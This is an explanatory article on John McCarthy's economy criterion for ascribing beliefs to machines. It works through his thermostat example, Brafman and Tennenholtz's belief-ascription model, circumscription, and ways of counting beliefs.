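# Parsimony in ascribing beliefs: why fewer and more stable beliefs are preferred

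## McCarthy's rule of economy and the account of belief around it

Parsimony in ascribing beliefs is the principle that an observer who explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs should ascribe no more beliefs than the explanation needs, and should prefer stable beliefs to changing ones. The system may be a person, a dog, a company or a machine. Behaviour alone is consistent with many different sets of beliefs. Someone who explains a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it believes the room is too cold could add that it also believes Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and nothing the thermostat did would count against the addition.

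John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, stated the principle in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), a paper written for a volume of philosophical essays on the field. It is the last of his seven criteria for judging whether an ascription of beliefs to a machine is good. An ascription is an observer's assignment of beliefs to a system, whether or not the system stores anything that looks like a sentence. The criterion takes up one short paragraph and is hard to follow without the account of belief around it.

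### Why ascribe beliefs to a program one can read

McCarthy holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He adds that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for human beings.

A program whose complete listing is available is a difficult case for McCarthy, because the listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and anyone can find out by simulating the two together, without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy accepts this but gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs anyway. First, the listing does not show the program's state at a given moment. People usually cannot observe that state directly, and the facts they can obtain may be easiest to state as beliefs and goals.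 Second, a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or the observer may not know the environment's initial conditions or laws, in cases where a prediction from the ascribed beliefs would need no computer. Third, some general statements about the program would not follow from any finite number of simulations. Fourth, a structure of beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than a listing. Fifth, this structure is likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough of the code to find how the program represents that belief and what produced it. Sixth, the difference between two programs, one of them perhaps hypothetical, may be easiest to describe as a difference in what they believe.

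McCarthy's best illustration is the time-sharing operating system, which let many users work on one computer as though each had his own. Programmers kept these systems running for years with small changes, and often repaired systems they had not written. If one user's program never gets its turn, the explanation may be that the system believes the user does not want to run anything, has just had his turn, or has used up his quota, or that it believes the program needs something the machine cannot currently supply. McCarthy writes that a maintainer can often test these hypotheses with "surprisingly little understanding of the internal workings of the program".

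McCarthy also gave a more everyday example from his own central heating. When it became too hot upstairs, there were two hypotheses to consider. Either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the flow of water. Both hypotheses were false, but they were sensible ones to investigate.

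He also illustrates an extreme case of slow simulation with a thought experiment in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Robots made of patterns of these cells could know the complete physics of their world and carry a record of its initial state. But any simulation they ran inside that world would go more slowly than the world itself, so it would never catch up with the present. Better mathematics could not give them an algorithm that predicts every configuration, because a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy claims that a successful robot in this world would need programs that ascribe purposes and beliefs to other robots, but he admits that he has no idea how to prove it.

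All six reasons concern the limits of the observer, which is why McCarthy calls them epistemological. They also imply that an ascription carries information only if it helps to distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the states it would have under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. If an observer ascribed the belief about Waterloo to every thermostat in every state, the ascription would not help to distinguish one thermostat or state from another.

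In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar practice, the intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, McCarthy (1990) sets it beside Dennett's physical stance, which explains a system through the physical interactions of its parts, and a design stance that complements both. In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy credits Dennett with similar views on why a Martian or a machine would need intellectual structures like ours. But the intentional stance applies to a system as a whole, whereas McCarthy wants criteria for ascribing particular mental qualities and declines to combine them into a single concept of mind. He promises to be "quite liberal" about ascribing some mental qualities even to primitive machines,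 but conservative in his criteria for ascribing any particular one.

### The belief predicate and its second-order definition

McCarthy represents an ascription of beliefs to a machine as a predicate, B(s, p), defined for each state s of the machine and each sentence p. B(s, p) is true if and only if the machine counts as believing p when it is in state s. McCarthy writes Bel(s) for the set of all sentences the machine counts as believing in state s.

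The sentences belong to the observer, who picks their language for convenience. Nothing in the account requires the machine to store sentences of that language or to represent them in any way. One can therefore speak of the beliefs of dogs, corporations and operating systems without supposing that they use English, and an observer who writes in English could, if he liked, put every belief into French. For the same reason a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold". The internal structure of that sentence is part of our language and no part of the thermostat's. (By 1979 McCarthy had come to prefer propositions, the abstract contents that sentences express, as the objects of belief, but he wrote the paper as though the objects were sentences, and nothing in the economy criterion turns on the choice.)

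An engineer who knows the structure of a single machine can easily make a table of what it believes in each state. McCarthy calls this an ad hoc first-order structural definition, "structural" because it refers to the machine's states and not its behaviour. He distrusts behavioural definitions of mental qualities because one quality can stop another from showing. For example, a man may think his neighbour is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also gives a reason from engineering. Programmers build mental qualities into a program to produce the behaviour they want, but there are many other ways to produce that behaviour, and the qualities do not always produce it, so nobody can infer the qualities from the behaviour.

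A general definition of belief would be a single predicate B(W, M, s, p) that is true when machine M, in state s and world W, believes p. It would have to work equally well for a strip of metal that bends with heat, a time-sharing system and a dog. McCarthy says he does not see how to give such a definition and thinks it impossible, though he has no proof.

McCarthy defines good ascriptions of belief and lets belief follow from them. He uses a second-order predicate, β(W, M, B), which applies to other predicates. It holds when B, a first-order predicate that applies to things like states and sentences, is a good notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. "Good" means that the beliefs B assigns to M agree with our ideas of what M would believe, though the beliefs themselves may well be false. The predicate β gives the observer criteria for criticising a proposed ascription, wherever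 the proposal came from.

The criteria apply to a whole belief predicate, not to individual beliefs. If pressed on whether the machine believes p in state s, McCarthy answers that it does provided B(s, p) is true for every reasonably good B. That test would establish few beliefs if the good predicates agreed on little, and β alone does not guarantee exactly one good predicate, or even any. This does not worry McCarthy much, because he expects two good solutions to be about as rare as two solutions to a cryptogram of reasonable length.

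### The seven criteria

McCarthy offers his list as an approximate second-order definition of belief. Shortened to a line each, the criteria are:

- 2.1: Bel(s) contains sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members.
- 2.2: Bel(s) changes reasonably as the state changes. New beliefs follow from old ones or arrive as communications or observations, and the set does not change too rapidly.
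- 2.3: The beliefs are as consistent as possible.
- 2.4: The machine, as far as possible, does what it believes will achieve its goals, and changes of internal state count as changes of belief where that is reasonable.
- 2.5: What the machine asserts is among its beliefs, unless the observer also ascribes to it a goal that involves lying.
- 2.6: The beliefs sometimes include introspective ones, such as a belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
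- 2.7: A more economical ascription is better than a less economical one.

McCarthy words most of these criteria as preferences, using "we like" or "prefer", and he gives no weights for trading one against another. They can conflict. A predicate that includes the obvious consequences of the machine's beliefs contains more beliefs than one that omits them, so 2.1 and 2.7 may favour different predicates. An observer may also have to add a belief to bring one more piece of behaviour under 2.4. McCarthy concedes that the criteria are somewhat vague. He expects more thought to sharpen them a little, but he wants to keep some vagueness because he thinks "belief" should cover a family of cases.

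### What criterion 2.7 asks for

McCarthy states his economy criterion in five sentences. He first says he prefers the more economical of two ascriptions, then explains what he means by economy. He likes an ascription better the "fewer beliefs we ascribe and the less they change with state", as long as it is "consistent with accounting for the behavior and the internal state changes".

That sentence expresses a preference for ascribing fewer beliefs and for ascribing beliefs that change less as the machine passes from one state to another. Both preferences apply only among ascriptions that account for the machine, meaning that its outputs and state changes follow from the ascribed beliefs and goals together with a rule of choice. The observer therefore should not drop a belief that is needed to account for the machine.

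McCarthy makes the claim about number precise for one special case. Take two belief predicates, B1 and B2, such that

∀s ∀p (B1(s, p) → B2(s, p)), but not conversely.

In every state, then, B2 includes all the beliefs that B1 does, and in at least one state it includes a belief that B1 leaves out. The rule is to prefer B1 if it accounts for all the state changes and outputs that B2 accounts for. For example, if B1 is a sensible ascription for a thermostat and B2 adds "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" in every state, B1 is preferable because the extra belief explains nothing. This comparison doesn't require counting beliefs, so it also works when the sets of beliefs are infinite. The formula doesn't rank two ascriptions when neither contains the other.

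It also does not measure stability. The Waterloo belief never changes, so B2 is as stable as B1. McCarthy gives no formula for "the less they change", although he asks for stability twice. Criterion 2.2 already requires that the set of beliefs should not change too rapidly with time.

McCarthy's third claim, a consequence of the formula, is that we shall prefer to assign no beliefs to stones that neither change nor behave, because the empty ascription, which contains no beliefs in any state, accounts for everything such a stone does. He ends the paragraph by adding that a belief predicate applying to a family of machines is preferable to one applying to a single machine. This does not follow from anything before it, because the formula compares predicates by what they contain, not by how many machines they cover.

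### How the criterion grew between 1976 and 1979

The economy criterion was much shorter three years earlier. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), a draft McCarthy filed on 29 April, already lists all seven criteria, with economy last, but gives economy only two sentences. One states the preference for economy, and the other concerns fewer beliefs that change less. McCarthy filed another draft, also titled *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), on 3 December, and it repeats both sentences word for word. Neither draft includes the formula, the stones or the families.

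The example of stones came from McCarthy's colleagues, including the philosopher Julius Moravcsik, who asked why the formalism did not allow stones to have beliefs. By February 1977 McCarthy had answered that any ascription of beliefs to a stone contains a smaller one, with no beliefs in it, that explains just as much. This answer puts the formal special case in ordinary words and is probably where the formula came from.

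McCarthy made other changes in the same direction between 1976 and 1979. In both 1976 drafts, he wrote that a practical theory of machines or humans may require mental qualities. In the version of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he filed on 30 April 1979, he wrote instead that mental qualities may be required to express "reasonably briefly" what is known about a machine's state. The drafts also lack the requirement that an ascription distinguish one state or one machine from another, and the last of the six reasons, which concerns the difference between two programs. The two oldest sentences of the criterion do little more than state a preference. McCarthy gave an exact condition only in response to an objection, and it covers just the number of beliefs.

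### The three-belief thermostat

The first example to which McCarthy applies his criteria is a thermostat, which is small enough to check by hand. It turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting and turns it off when the temperature is a degree above. In the two-degree range between, it leaves the heat as it is. The simplest belief predicate, according to McCarthy, uses only three sentences:

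| Temperature | Ascribed belief | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below the setting | "The room is too cold" | Tells the furnace so, and the heat comes on |
| Within the two-degree range | "The room is OK" | Nothing; the heat stays on or off, as it was |
| A degree or more above the setting | "The room is too hot" | Tells the furnace so, and the heat goes off |

He ascribes one goal to go with them, "The room should be OK". He ascribes no beliefs about the weather, Waterloo or the thermostat's own beliefs, and none about whether the heat is on. A belief about the heat would explain nothing further, since the middle row shows that the thermostat does the same thing whether the heat is on or off.

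McCarthy checks the predicate against his own criteria. The thermostat's beliefs arise from observation and lead to action that serves its goal. There is no reasoning to examine, and the thermostat communicates only commands. McCarthy also says the belief structure is consistent because the beliefs are independent of one another. This is a slip, or at least loosely put, since a room cannot be too hot and too cold at once. The structure is consistent because the thermostat has only one of the three beliefs at a time.

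McCarthy says that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and he defends ascribing them partly to provoke people who regard all such talk as sloppy. The benefit is modest for one thermostat but grows for the whole class of possible thermostats, because the ascribed beliefs stay the same while the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature vary. If somebody has cut the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help the person who has to fix it. Complexity has little to do with whether ascribing beliefs is useful. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* notes that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats.

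McCarthy also mentions a slightly more complex predicate, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature should be and another about what it is. He finds it unclear which predicate is better. The three sentences are enough for everyday purposes, but an observer who wants to allow for thermometer errors needs to ascribe beliefs about the temperature itself. "The room is too cold" can be false because of a bad reading or a wrong setting, and the three-sentence version does not distinguish these cases.

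## What it takes for beliefs to account for behaviour

Under McCarthy's economy criterion, the smaller of two ascriptions is preferable only if it accounts for all the outputs and state changes that the larger one does. McCarthy does not define "accounts for". If the phrase covers any explanation from which the behaviour follows, the criterion leads to an absurd result.

### Why a physical explanation cannot do the accounting

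Suppose an observer has a complete physical description of a thermostat, including the metal strip that bends as it warms. He can derive everything the thermostat will do from this description without ascribing any beliefs to it. If an ascription may rely on the description to account for behaviour, then ascribing no beliefs accounts for as much as ascribing any number of them. The empty set of beliefs is contained in every other set, so McCarthy's formula ranks it above the others.

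The argument applies equally to an operating system, because its program listing determines its behaviour. It also applies to people if the laws of physics govern what their bodies do. Nobody has a complete physical description of a person, but the argument holds as long as one is possible. Under the rule, we would then ascribe no beliefs to anybody.

McCarthy wants criteria that separate good ascriptions from bad ones, so he can't have meant a criterion that favours ascribing no beliefs, whatever the system.

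Allowing physical explanations for only some of the behaviour doesn't help. An observer could keep the beliefs "The room is too cold" and "The room is OK" and drop "The room is too hot", because the bending strip explains why the heat goes off. He could then drop the other two in the same way.

Criterion 2.4 suggests a narrower meaning of "account for". It requires that the machine do what it believes will achieve its goals, and McCarthy adds in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that he will like a belief predicate better the more behaviour he can "account for in this way". If the phrase means the same in criterion 2.7, accounting for behaviour means deriving it from beliefs, goals and a rule of choice. On that reading, the empty ascription fails for the thermostat, because a goal and a rule of choice without beliefs about the room don't explain why it sends the furnace the message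 "too cold" at one time and "too hot" at another.

This restriction applies only to the inside of the machine. An observer still needs physical facts about the machine's surroundings to predict the effects of its actions. When McCarthy's house overheated, the controller's beliefs could explain why it tried to shut off the hot water, but explaining the heat required knowing that the valve was stuck.

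Criterion 2.4 is still vague about how a machine chooses its actions. A machine that does what it believes will achieve its goals may be unsure which action will achieve them, and McCarthy gives no rule for such cases.

### Brafman and Tennenholtz's model

The computer scientists Brafman and Tennenholtz made this kind of accounting precise. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they asked what links a system's physical level with its beliefs, and when we can treat something as having beliefs at all. They explain their answer in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* with a robot that has to find a small can at one of three positions, A, B or C. The robot can move in any direction and recognise the can from 2 metres away.

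In their model, Brafman and Tennenholtz call the agent's states local states. The robot's local state consists of its position reading and whether it has seen the can. The environment's states differ in this example only in where the can is. A possible world is a local state and an environment state that can occur together. A transition function gives the world that follows when the agent takes a given action in a given world. Nothing in the model is random, and the environment does not act on its own.

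An agent can't tell apart two worlds in which it has the same local state. PW(l) is the set of all worlds in which the agent's local state is l, and the agent knows whatever is true in all of them. The robot in the example has a perfect position reading, so it knows where it is. It doesn't know where the can is until it has seen the can, because PW(l) includes a world for each of the can's three possible positions.

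An agent can believe more than it knows. For each local state l, a belief assignment selects from PW(l) a non-empty set of worlds that the agent considers plausible. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this set B(l) and require its worlds to be consistent with what the agent has already done. We can define a belief predicate of McCarthy's kind from this by saying that an agent in state l believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every world in B(l). For example, if the robot considers A and B the only plausible locations for the can, it believes that the can is not at C, although it does not know this.

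The next component is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible future according to how much the agent prefers it. The robot's utility is 30 minus the number of metres it travels before it reaches the can. Suppose it considers A and B plausible and plans to go to A first, then to B if the can isn't there. A is about 11 metres from the start, and B is about 4 metres from A. The plan has a utility of 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this pair of numbers the plan's perceived outcome. It includes no number for C, because the robot doesn't consider C plausible.

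The agent also needs a way to compare perceived outcomes, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call a decision criterion. For example, an agent using maximin chooses the plan with the best worst case, while an agent using the principle of indifference chooses the plan with the best average. The plan of going to A and then to B scores 15 under maximin and 17 under the principle of indifference.

The robot can do better by heading for the point halfway between A and B, from which it could recognise a can at either position. If B is no farther from the start than A, the halfway point is less than 11 metres away, and the can is 2 metres beyond it. The robot would then travel less than 13 metres whether the can is at A or B, for a utility of more than 17. Heading between A and B is therefore better than going to A first by both criteria.

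Brafman and Tennenholtz connect beliefs to behaviour through what they call the agency hypothesis, the assumption that in every state the agent follows a plan whose perceived outcome is the best available by its decision criterion. To ascribe beliefs, the observer takes the agent's observed behaviour, utility function and decision criterion as given, and looks for a belief assignment that makes the agency hypothesis true. This makes criterion 2.4 precise. The beliefs account for the behaviour if an agent with those beliefs, that utility function and that decision criterion would have done what the observer saw.

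### Which beliefs fit the robot's path

Suppose the observer sees the robot set off on the left-hand side, towards the gap between A and B. With three positions, there are seven non-empty sets of worlds that it might consider plausible. Brafman and Tennenholtz rule out most of them quickly:

- If the robot considered only one position plausible, it would go straight there.
- If it considered B and C plausible, it would head farther to the right.
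- If it considered all three plausible, a path along the middle would be better.

They conclude that the robot considers A and B plausible. They don't discuss the set {A, C}, which is harder to rule out. A robot that expected the can at A or C might also begin on the left, to check A before crossing to C. Ruling out this set would require knowing the exact distances or seeing more of the path.

From the ascription {A, B}, the observer can also predict that the robot will keep to its course until it can see whether the can is at A or B. If the robot sees the can at B, the observer removes A from the plausible worlds and expects the robot to turn right.

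In this model, an agent with fewer beliefs has more plausible worlds, because adding a world to B(l) can only reduce the number of sentences true in every world in the set. The most economical ascription would therefore be total ignorance, in which B(l) is all of PW(l) and the agent believes only what it knows. This isn't quite McCarthy's empty ascription, because the robot would still believe what it knows about its own position.

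Brafman and Tennenholtz give an algorithm that searches in this order. It starts with all the worlds that are possible in the agent's initial state and removes those that don't fit the agent's behaviour in that state or later ones. If every world fits, the result is total ignorance. If none is left, the agent has no belief assignment of the kind they are looking for. They describe the result as the belief assignment that makes the fewest assumptions. Total ignorance doesn't fit the robot's behaviour, because a robot that considered all three positions plausible would have gone up the middle. The belief that the can is not at C is needed to explain why the robot kept to the left.

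### When there are beliefs that fit

Some behaviour does not fit any beliefs. Brafman and Tennenholtz characterise a class of "goal-seeking" agents that their model fits, and suggest two criteria for choosing between models that fit the same agent, in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997). They give exact conditions for agents that use maximin in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (1997).

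In this version, the observer knows how the agent would rank all its actions in every local state, and so what it would do if its favourite action became unavailable. The observer also knows the agent's utility for each action in each state of the environment, and no two of these utilities are equal. The agent's beliefs are an ordering of states by plausibility. The agent considers only the most plausible of the states it can't rule out, and applies maximin to those.

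Take a robot that must choose between a bridge, which may be closed, and a longer road. Its utilities are:

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 4 | 1 |
| Take the road | 3 | 2 |

The worst-case payoff is 1 for the bridge and 2 for the road, so a robot using maximin would take the road if it considered both that the bridge might be open and that it might be closed. If it takes the bridge without knowing whether the bridge is open, it must be ignoring the possibility that the bridge is closed. The observer can therefore conclude that the robot treats "open" as more plausible than "closed". Brafman and Tennenholtz use the agent's choices to define such a relation between any two states, and then state two conditions.

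First, the relation must not be circular. Suppose a robot ignored snow when the alternative was rain, ignored fog when the alternative was snow, and ignored rain when the alternative was fog. No ordering by plausibility could account for all three choices.

The second condition concerns larger sets of states. Suppose the agent prefers action a to action b in some local state. Of the most plausible states there, let s be the one where b turns out worst. The agent must then also prefer a to b when the only possibilities are s and any one of the other most plausible states.

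Brafman and Tennenholtz show that some plausibility ordering fits the agent if and only if both conditions hold. But an observer who has seen only one path can't check the conditions, because they also cover choices the agent never had to make.

The conditions also depend on the observer's knowing the utilities in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that if he may choose the utilities freely, he never needs the plausibility ordering: any choices that he can model with one, he can also model without one. The bridge example shows how. Suppose the utilities are instead:

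| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 4 | 2 |
| Take the road | 1 | 3 |

The robot's choices are the same as before. It takes the bridge if it knows that the bridge is open and the road if it knows that the bridge is closed. If it doesn't know, it takes the bridge, because the worst outcome is now worth 2 for the bridge and 1 for the road. But it no longer needs to believe that the bridge is open to make this choice, because it most wants to avoid taking the long road unnecessarily.

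This is another way that preferring fewer beliefs can remove beliefs we would want to keep. An observer who could always adjust the utilities would prefer to say that the robot believes nothing about the bridge, since he would then ascribe fewer beliefs. To prevent this, he needs independent grounds for ascribing goals. For machines, Brafman and Tennenholtz find these grounds in the designer's purposes, which the machine serves. McCarthy's criterion 2.4 also helps a little, because it treats goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...". An observer who removes a belief by adding a goal therefore doesn't necessarily ascribe fewer beliefs.

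What an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour also depends on how the observer assumes the agent chooses its actions. Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, gives the example of an agent that moves between points on a map. The agent starts at A and wants to reach E, two moves away through C, but it first moves to F. An observer who assumes that the agent picks a shortest route at the start and sticks to it can't explain this move and concludes that the agent isn't rational. If he assumes only that the agent avoids useless steps, he can take it to be following a five-move route, and he expects it to go on to H. If he assumes that the agent wants a shortest route but may reconsider on the way, he expects it to notice its mistake and return to A. Lang's agent knows the whole map, so the observer is inferring its plans, not its beliefs, but an observer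 inferring beliefs would also have to choose among these assumptions.

Under the agency hypothesis, as for the first of these observers, a single choice that is not the best available rules out an ascription. McCarthy asks only that the machine's behaviour be "somewhat rational", and prefers predicates that account for more of it. His economy formula works with this looser standard because the smaller ascription has to account only for the behaviour that the larger one accounts for, and both may leave some behaviour unexplained.

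### Whether three beliefs account for a thermostat

McCarthy wants an ascription to account for a machine's internal state changes as well as its outputs. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, beliefs explain the agent's actions, but the transition function determines how its local state changes.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test for whether a physical system can be interpreted as having beliefs and acting on them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state of its environment. The test takes a system whose output depends on its internal state, and checks whether its internal states can stand for beliefs about the hidden state of the environment and whether its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs and a goal. The paper offers this as an alternative to asking whether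 the intentional stance predicts the system better than the physical stance does. By that comparison, we would never ascribe beliefs to a system with a complete physical description, since nothing could improve on the physical predictions. The proposed test instead requires the beliefs to match the physical description, so the description can't replace them.

Strictly speaking, the three beliefs and one goal that McCarthy ascribes to his thermostat don't explain why it sends messages to the furnace. If the thermostat does what it believes will achieve its goal, it must also believe that telling the furnace about the cold will help. An observer could add this belief, which would be the same in every state. Or the observer could do as Brafman and Tennenholtz do, and put the effects of actions into the transition function and assume that the agent chooses as though it knew them.

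The thermostat leaves the heat as it is within the two-degree range around the setting, so something has to store whether the heat is on. McCarthy doesn't say what, but his thermostat sends messages, which suggests that the furnace stores this by continuing to act on the last message. If so, the thermostat needs only three internal states, one for each belief, and every change of state is a change of belief.

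Suppose instead that the thermostat is itself a switch, with a contact that stays closed while the heat is on. It then has four states:

| Temperature | Ascribed belief | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Below the range | "The room is too cold" | Closed |
| In the range, after being below it | "The room is OK" | Closed |
| Above the range | "The room is too hot" | Open |
| In the range, after being above it | "The room is OK" | Open |

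If the thermostat's output is the position of the contact, the three beliefs don't account for it. In the second and fourth rows, the belief and the goal are the same but the outputs differ, so no rule of choice that uses only the present belief and the goal could produce both. The observer can avoid this problem by treating only the opening and closing of the contact as outputs. The rule "If the room is OK, do nothing" then covers both rows.

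The internal states remain a problem. Every change of state comes with a change of belief as the temperature moves into and out of the range, but an observer who knows only that the thermostat believes the room is OK can't tell which of two states it is in, or whether the furnace will keep heating the room. He could work this out from the thermostat's last belief other than "The room is OK", so three beliefs are enough if the accounting may use past ones. If it may use only present beliefs, he has to add one such as "The heat is on". The economy criterion would not count against the addition, because the larger set of beliefs would account for something that the smaller one does not.

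McCarthy might reply that the position of the contact is only a detail of the mechanism. Criterion 2.4 allows this to some extent, since under it state changes are regarded as changes of belief only where that is reasonable. Criterion 2.7 has no such exception. An observer who used the contact to explain why the heat stays on would be using a physical explanation in place of a belief.

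## Fewer beliefs: inclusion, counting and description length

In McCarthy's formula, one ascription has "fewer beliefs" than another exactly when it is contained in the other. An observer could also count the beliefs, or measure how long the ascription is when written down. These three measures don't always give the same result.

### Inclusion

Inclusion works well for ruling out unnecessary beliefs, such as a thermostat's belief about Waterloo. That belief is still ruled out if an observer ascribes it only in the cold states.

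The same test counts against McCarthy's own example. He calls the three-sentence predicate the simplest one for a thermostat, but an observer could drop "The room is OK" and ascribe no belief in the two-degree range. The thermostat would still do nothing there, since it would have no belief that the room is not OK. Its three states would still have different sets of beliefs, one of them empty, so changes of state would still be changes of belief. The predicate with two beliefs is therefore better by the formula than the one with three.

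One can defend the third belief on the grounds that an agent with no belief about the room is ignorant rather than satisfied. This difference would matter if a thermostat also had a state in which its sensor had failed, because the observer would then need "The room is OK" to distinguish a comfortable room from a failed sensor. McCarthy's thermostat has no such state, so the belief seems redundant.

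Inclusion doesn't settle the case McCarthy left open, in which the thermostat has one belief about the setting and another about the reading. In a cold room it might believe "The temperature should be 20 degrees" and "The temperature is 18 degrees". This belief predicate shares no sentences with the three-sentence one, so neither contains the other.

An observer might try to make the two predicates comparable by adding obvious consequences, following criterion 2.1. For example, a setting of 20 and a reading of 18 imply "The room is too cold". With the consequences added, the setting-and-reading predicate contains the three-sentence one in every state, so the formula applies. The three-sentence predicate is then better if it accounts for everything the other accounts for. It does account for all the messages to the furnace. But if the temperature falls from 18 to 17 degrees, the metal strip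 inside the thermostat bends further, while the belief "The room is too cold" stays the same. If the position of the strip is part of the machine's state, the three-sentence predicate misses a state change, and the formula again doesn't rank the two. The result therefore depends on how finely the observer describes the states.

### Circumscription

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy hoped to treat mental qualities more formally in later work, and pointed to two of his 1977 papers as models. One was about circumscription, a rule for "jumping to conclusions". Under this rule, one assumes that an object lacks a property unless the facts force the object to have it.

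McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) explains the rule with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests crossing by a bridge upstream. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge, but nothing requires one either, so circumscription allows the conclusion that there is none. That conclusion would no longer follow if the puzzle mentioned a bridge, whereas in ordinary logic adding facts never invalidates a conclusion.

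For a sentence A(P) that states some facts about a predicate P, McCarthy writes the rule as

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

Here Φ stands for any predicate in the language. Suppose that A still holds when Φ replaces P, and that Φ applies only to things P applies to. Then, according to the rule, P applies only to things Φ applies to, so the two coincide and no predicate smaller than P satisfies A.

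The economy formula has almost the same form as the circumscription formula. If P is a belief predicate B, and A(B) is the requirement that B account for the machine's outputs and state changes, then circumscribing B means ascribing only the beliefs needed to meet that requirement. McCarthy doesn't make this substitution in either paper, but his results about circumscription still apply, and they reveal some gaps in the inclusion test.

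First, there may be more than one smallest ascription. If we know only that A is a block or B is a block, we can conclude by circumscription that either A is the only block or B is the only block, but not which. Similarly, "The room is too cold" and "The room needs heat" might each explain why the thermostat sends its message. An observer who ascribes both can drop either one, but not both, and inclusion gives no reason to keep one rather than the other.

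There may also be no smallest ascription. McCarthy notes that minimal models, the interpretations in which a predicate applies to as few things as the facts allow, do not always exist. For example, suppose a machine counts stars and never stops, and an observer explains each step by ascribing the belief "There are at least n stars" for every number n. He can drop the belief about ten stars because it follows from the belief about eleven. He can drop others in the same way as long as infinitely many remain, so any set of beliefs that is sufficient can be reduced further.

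Circumscription also has a safeguard that the economy formula lacks. McCarthy compares two models only if they agree on everything except P. Similarly, an observer of a machine would keep its goals and rule of choice fixed while removing beliefs. Otherwise, as in the example of the robot at the bridge, the observer could change the robot's utilities and explain the same choices without the belief that the bridge was open.

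McCarthy calls circumscription a rule of conjecture. In a river-crossing puzzle, by convention, nothing is relevant beyond what the puzzle mentions, but someone sitting by a real river should treat "There is no bridge" as a hypothesis. An observer who leaves out a belief as redundant should be equally cautious, because the machine may later do something he can't explain without that belief.

### Counting

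We can compare ascriptions by counting beliefs when neither ascription contains the other. McCarthy's ascription gives the thermostat three possible beliefs, of which it holds one at a time. The alternative gives it beliefs about the dial's setting and the thermometer's reading. If the dial and the thermometer each have 30 marks, that makes 60 possible beliefs, of which the thermostat holds two at a time. McCarthy's ascription has fewer beliefs both in total and at any one time.

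Counting stops working when the observer includes obvious consequences. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, describes Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on. She would agree to any of these if asked, and would be surprised to find it false. If these are all beliefs, Cynthia has infinitely many, and adding one about Waterloo doesn't increase the number, so counting gives no reason to leave it out. Inclusion still rules it out, because the set without the extra belief is a proper subset of the set with it.

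An obvious remedy is to count only a base, a small set of beliefs from which the others follow. Philosophers who think that beliefs are representations stored in the mind make a similar distinction between core beliefs, which the mind stores, and tacit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from the core ones. If Cynthia stores "There are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", she can derive that there are fewer than five bottles there, that there is beer in the fridge, and so on.

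Schwitzgebel objects that no evidence shows which beliefs are the core ones. Cynthia might store "There's beer in the fridge" and derive the belief about Lucky Lager, or the reverse, or she might store both or neither. He doubts that measuring her response times or brain activity could show which. This is a serious problem for a theory that places the core beliefs in Cynthia's head, but less serious for McCarthy, whose observer chooses sentences for convenience and makes no claim about what the machine stores.

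But the observer still has to choose a base, and he can make it almost any size. For example, he can turn any finite base into a single belief by joining its sentences with "and".

The same beliefs can come from different bases of the same size. Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, considers an agent that believes φ, ψ and "if φ then ψ". Let φ be "The window is open" and ψ be "The room is cold". The agent may have started with φ and the conditional and inferred ψ. Or it may have started with φ and ψ and inferred the conditional, since in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its second half is. We can't tell from the three beliefs alone which two it started with.

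Jago uses this example against Dennett, whose rule ascribes far more beliefs than McCarthy's. Dennett would start by ascribing all the truths that are relevant to a system's interests and that its experience has made available. He would also assume that the system believes everything these truths imply, then revise downwards where it turns out to be less rational. Jago points out that, on this starting assumption, a first-year student would do very well in a logic exam, and a chess player who knew the rules would find every winning line. He thinks there is no principled way to revise downwards, partly because the observer can't tell which beliefs the agent derived from which. To avoid ascribing beliefs that people could never work out, Jago proposes building up from a small set of beliefs and assuming only a limited ability to reason. McCarthy's rule also favours fewer beliefs, but its purpose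 is to exclude those that explain nothing.

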